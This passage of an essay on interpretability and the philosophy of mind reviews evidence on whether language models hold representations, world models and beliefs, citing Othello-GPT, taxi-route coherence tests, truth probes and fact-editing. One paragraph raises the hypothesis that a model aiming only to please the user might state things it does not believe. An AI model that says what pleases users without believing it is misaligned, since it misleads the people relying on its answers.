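The correction procedure is easiest to apply in the last situation in the table, but that situation can't help us determine which content is right, because all three columns agree. The other situations could help if a theory such as teleosemantics first specifies what success is. Without such a theory, a researcher who assumes the pattern is about the grid will count the effect of a misprint as an error, one who assumes it is about frequencies will count the same activation as accurate, and neither will be able to prove the other wrong from the activation itself.

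Nobody seems to have run this test on the word grid. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one grid position to another, and the model's predictions changed to match the new position. Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced activations with ones from another graph. Both experiments displaced working activations. They suggest that a misplaced activation *could* cause a wrong prediction, but they don't show that the model's own mistakes arise this way.

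Wurgaft and colleagues report that when Llama-3.1-8B answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, it assigned most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to the days next to it. We would expect this from an analogue format, where a small disturbance to the activation leads to a small error. It would also happen if the activation were exactly right and later layers were imprecise.

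Studies of other tasks suggest that many errors arise after the point where researchers probe the activations. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave language models 400 descriptions of medical cases, 144 of them hazardous. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time, far better than the model's own answers. Basu then tried several ways of using internal information to make the models catch the hazards they had missed, but the best method corrected only a minority of these errors. If the model relied on the probed state, most of these errors weren't misrepresentations, because that state was right. But the model may have relied on some other state, which could have been wrong.

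Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained simple probes on a model that was adding three-digit numbers. The probes could read both the correct sum and the answer the model was going to give, whether or not that answer was right. When the model was wrong, a researcher who had trained only one of these probes would therefore judge its internal state accurate or mistaken depending on which one they had trained. The activation for a word on the grid could likewise contain both its right place and a wrong one, so an error test has to establish which of them the prediction follows.

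## Evidence for a richer status: world models and beliefs

Researchers sometimes say that a state is part of the model's *world model*, or that it is one of the model's beliefs. These are stronger claims than saying that the state represents something. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature, controls the heating and can be wrong, yet hardly anyone would say that it has a model of the house or believes that the kitchen is cold. Both claims are about how a state works together with many others, so testing one state at a time can't establish them.

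### What counts as a world model

Millière and Buckner start from a minimal definition of a world model, in which the relations among a system's states must mirror those among things in its surroundings, and the system's success must depend on that match. Some researchers also require global coherence, meaning that the states follow the rules of the whole domain and don't contradict one another. Others require offline use, where the system works through possible futures before it acts.

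Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the basic idea into an equation that researchers can test. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ what the network observes of it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that computes the activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions $g$ and $\varphi$ such that

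$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner sees a living room through a camera, and $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. The equation holds if a simple probe $g$ can compute that position from the robot's activations.

A successful probe would satisfy this equation, so they add further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, and *emergent* only if none can compute it from the output. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network does. A world model may also be *local*, meaning it works only for certain kinds of input. They suspect that we can hope to find only local models in general-purpose systems.

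Finding a map in a model's activations may not be enough to meet the condition about learning. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activations of Llama 2 models contain linear maps of places and dates. But counts of how often words occur together already contain rough linear models of geography, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that more work is needed to show that the network learned its map.

### Othello-GPT

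The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which player holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another version on games that excluded one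 of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games was only 0.02%.

The probes that read the board with 1.7% error were small nonlinear networks. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so its accuracy depended heavily on Othello-GPT's training. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, and checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board. They counted as errors any illegal moves among the top predictions and any legal moves missing from them. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially persuasive because the model can't have seen those positions in training.

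Linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20% at every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. Adding a single vector per layer to change the owner of a disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong description of the feature.

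In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and that an unsupervised method matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small network.

### A board or a bag of rules?

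If Othello-GPT computes legal moves from an internal board state, it should compute the full board state first. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board state. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler method could be enough to predict them. Yet editing the internal board state in late games still changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits operate in parallel.

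In 2024, Lin and colleagues described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". Millière and Buckner explain that, on this account, the network chooses moves by combining many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than by following a single compact procedure. Goldstein and Levinstein describe thousands of such rules leading from board positions to moves.

This is a good objection to global coherence, but a weaker one to the claim that the network meets the minimal definition. A rule such as "this square is legal if the next one is yours and the one after it is mine" requires information about who owns those squares. The interventions show that the network gets at least some of that information from the activations that the probes identified. A patchwork of rules can therefore use a representation of the board, even if it does so imperfectly.

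Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, expect such mixtures in language models generally. They distinguish forming a concept, tracking facts about the state of the world, and finding a principle that unifies many facts, and argue that mechanisms for all three coexist with crude shortcuts. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a particular task. For Othello-GPT, the answer may depend on the stage of the game.

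### Testing whether a world model is coherent

Researchers can also test coherence from a model's outputs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It proves that a model that allows exactly the valid next steps in every state has recovered the world's rules, but a model that is right almost every time may have learned nothing about the world.

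Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random regardless of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one but not the other. A test that checks only the next move can't show whether the model distinguishes the two boards.

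Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead in two tests. In the *compression* test, two different sequences lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that the rules allow from the first state but not the second, and let $A(s)$ be the set that the model allows after sequence $s$. One of the scores is

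$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (A(s_1) \setminus A(s_2))|}{|B|},$$

the share of these continuations that the model allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The random player in Connect-4 allows everything after every sequence, so it scores zero.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were valid. The models usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current location. Yet they did poorly on the tests. The street map the team reconstructed from each model's outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the team introduced detours.

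Othello-GPT did well on these tests when trained on random games and badly when trained on championship games. Millière and Buckner cite this work as evidence that Othello-GPT isn't coherent, but that is true only of the championship version. Passing these tests doesn't refute the view that the model uses many local rules, because an untidy mechanism can also produce coherent outputs.

For the same reason, passing them doesn't prove that a network contains a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and it would be unhelpful to say that such a program models the game. A convincing case for a world model needs both coherent outputs and internal states that produce them.

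There is less evidence for offline use. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to choose one. This isn't surprising for the version trained on random legal moves, since planning wouldn't have improved its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more promising case from 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry, features for a rhyming word become active before it writes the line ending in that word. However, choosing a line's last word in advance is simpler than working out how the world would respond to different actions.

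### What a belief adds

A language model given a novel in which Paris is the capital of Germany needs to represent that claim to continue the story well, but this doesn't mean that the model takes the claim to be true. Belief, like desire, is a *propositional attitude*, a stance towards something that can be true or false.

Chalmers's programme of *propositional interpretability* aims to find propositional attitudes, such as belief, in AI systems, not just active concepts. Identifying the active concepts doesn't distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", or establish whether a model accepts, rejects or merely considers either claim. According to Millière and Buckner, Chalmers looks for "generalized" attitudes, which leave out features specific to human belief and desire. A researcher can then ask whether a state plays the role of a belief without first deciding whether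 the model has a mind like ours.

*Activation oracles*, which Goldstein and Levinstein mention among recent methods, look like a useful tool for this. They are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The answers can be whole propositions, but an oracle can also draw on what it learned in its own training, so it needs the same kind of controls as a powerful probe to show that an answer comes from the activations.

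Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the state tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** it respects logical relations, so a model that treats a claim as true treats its negation as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same method reads the state in different domains, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

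Beliefs can be false, so accuracy can't require the state to be right every time. But if a supposed belief state had no connection with the truth, there would be little reason to interpret it as the model's view of what is true.

### Why a truth probe can fail

Several teams have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular versions of these probes on the negations of statements from the training data, the probes did worse than chance.

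A result below chance is informative, because a probe that found nothing relevant would be right about half the time. Suppose a probe had learned to recognise familiar combinations of words. It would accept "Paris is the capital of France" and reject "Paris is the capital of Germany". If inserting "not" barely changed its output, it would also accept "Paris is not the capital of France" and reject "Paris is not the capital of Germany", both wrongly. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly suspected that the probes had picked up a property such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

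The failure shows that these probes didn't find a general representation of truth, but the models may still have one that a better probe could find. As of 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the evidence on whether models have beliefs as inconclusive.

Degrees of belief are even harder to measure. Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that all three common methods are unreliable. The first is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer varies from one attempt to the next. The second is to count how often the model gives the same answer, but the count depends on settings the user chooses, such as how much randomness to allow. The third is to use output probabilities, but these apply to words, and it is unclear how to get from the probability of the word "yes" to the model's confidence in a claim.

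A 2024 study by Shai and colleagues avoids some of these problems because the right degrees of belief were known. They trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states, where an ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state after every token. The arrangement of the models' activations reflected these probabilities, even when the ideal arrangement was a fractal. The activations also contained information about tokens beyond the next one. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the encoded probabilities as the transformer's "credences". That seems reasonable if the word means only that the activations encode the right probabilities, but the geometry alone doesn't show that the model uses them.

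### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends attributing tacit knowledge to language models, which is a weaker claim than attributing beliefs to them. Tacit knowledge, an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies, lies between looking up an explicitly stored rule and merely conforming to a rule, which means behaving as it says for whatever reason. If all the cats in a set of pictures have pointy ears and slitted pupils, a classifier may conform to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils at the same time. To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, the classifier needs an internal structure that makes that rule the right explanation of its behavior.

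Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that concern the same fact must lead to their outputs through a shared internal cause. Those inputs must also have something in common that triggers this cause. For instance, one structure should produce the answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorised the answer to each question separately could give the same answers without any shared cause.

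Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition, because the pattern for a word like "coffee" changes with its context. Budding relaxes this condition to require only that inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors. For the second condition, Budding relies on work by Meng and colleagues, who edited one MLP layer of a language model so that it would say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The change usually held when the prompt was paraphrased and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the edit had altered a shared cause of the model's answers to the different phrasings.

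Budding calls this evidence preliminary and notes that Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. If researchers can write a new fact into a layer that didn't hold the old one, a successful edit is weak evidence of how the model produced its original answer. A successful edit does suggest that the later processing treats different versions of the question alike.

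Even if Budding is right, tacit knowledge isn't necessarily belief. Speakers may tacitly know a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it, and they use this knowledge mainly to form sentences. Beliefs can guide a much wider range of actions.

### Do models have beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Beliefs must also help produce action, and philosophers disagree about what this involves.

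According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, whatever happens inside it. Coding agents support this view, because they divide a goal into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein mention complications: users set the agents' goals, sessions often begin without memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals. According to *representationalism*, a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this view to be easier to apply, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

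They think instability is the most serious threat to both views. A slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to explain if stable beliefs guide it. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lead the model to say different things in different conversations without believing all of them.

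The second reply needs a way to find out what a model believes independently of what it says, something like a reliable truth probe. The first reply avoids that difficulty, but it makes beliefs very short-lived and harder to use for predicting what a model will do in the next conversation. Predicting what people will do is one of the main reasons for attributing beliefs to them.

### States that form within one prompt

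The word grid is at best a local world model, since it exists only while the model processes a particular walk. It also has trouble with the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set, though they don't discuss it. Give each word on the 4-by-4 grid a horizontal coordinate, for example 1, 0.45, −0.45 and −1 along the top and bottom rows and 1.12, 0.50, −0.50 and −1.12 along the two middle rows. The average coordinate of a word's neighbours is then always about 0.78 times its own. If the model gives every neighbour $j$ of word $i$ the same probability,

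$$z_i \approx \frac{1}{0.78}\sum_j p(j \mid i)\,z_j.$$

One weighted sum of the output probabilities therefore gives each word's horizontal position, and another gives its vertical position. Any model that does the task well has the map in its outputs, so the map isn't emergent in their sense. A table of how often each word follows every other word in the prompt contains nearly the same probabilities, so whether the map counts as learned depends on whether we treat the raw text or that table as the input.

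Vafa and colleagues' coherence tests would be too easy here. The current word always reveals the current square, so a model that only copied could pass them. A harder version would put "apple" on two distant squares, so that the model needs earlier words to know which one the walk has reached. The researcher would also leave out certain sequences, such as "bird, apple, house", while still showing the steps from "bird" to that "apple" and from that "apple" to "house". A circuit that matched only "apple" would mix up the neighbours of the two squares, and one that matched "bird, apple" would miss "house". A model that tracked its position should avoid both mistakes. None of the word-grid studies described so far includes such a test. They also don't show a model using the grid's geometry offline, since the models that answered two-step questions may have chained lookups.

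One proposition the model might believe is that "apple" is next to "bird". The table applies Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief to this proposition and lists tests that the same studies don't include.

| Standard | Evidence so far | Test still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe on Qwen3-4B told neighbours from other words with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. | Check whether the state follows the walk or a false statement about the grid when the prompt contains both. |
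| Coherence | "Apple" is as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "apple", but this is true of any distance. | Deny a link in words and see whether the two activations move apart. |
| Uniformity | The plane of the grid changes when the words change places. | Train a probe on links from walks and try it on links stated in sentences. |
| Use | Removing the grid's directions lowers accuracy, perhaps by damaging the tags used for copying. | Change one link in the activations and see whether answers to several kinds of question change to match. |

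The "belief" in Bigelow and colleagues' formula doesn't fill these gaps, because it comes from output probabilities and so faces the problem Keeling and Street describe.

Short duration alone doesn't rule out belief. Philosophers distinguish *dispositional* beliefs, which people have even while asleep, from *occurrent* ones, which are active at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights could store dispositional beliefs and its activations could carry occurrent ones. They use this to answer Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. New activations can reflect new evidence in the prompt, even though the weights are frozen. But the activation at an earlier "apple" token stays as it was, so any revision of a belief about "apple" would have to happen across a series of states.
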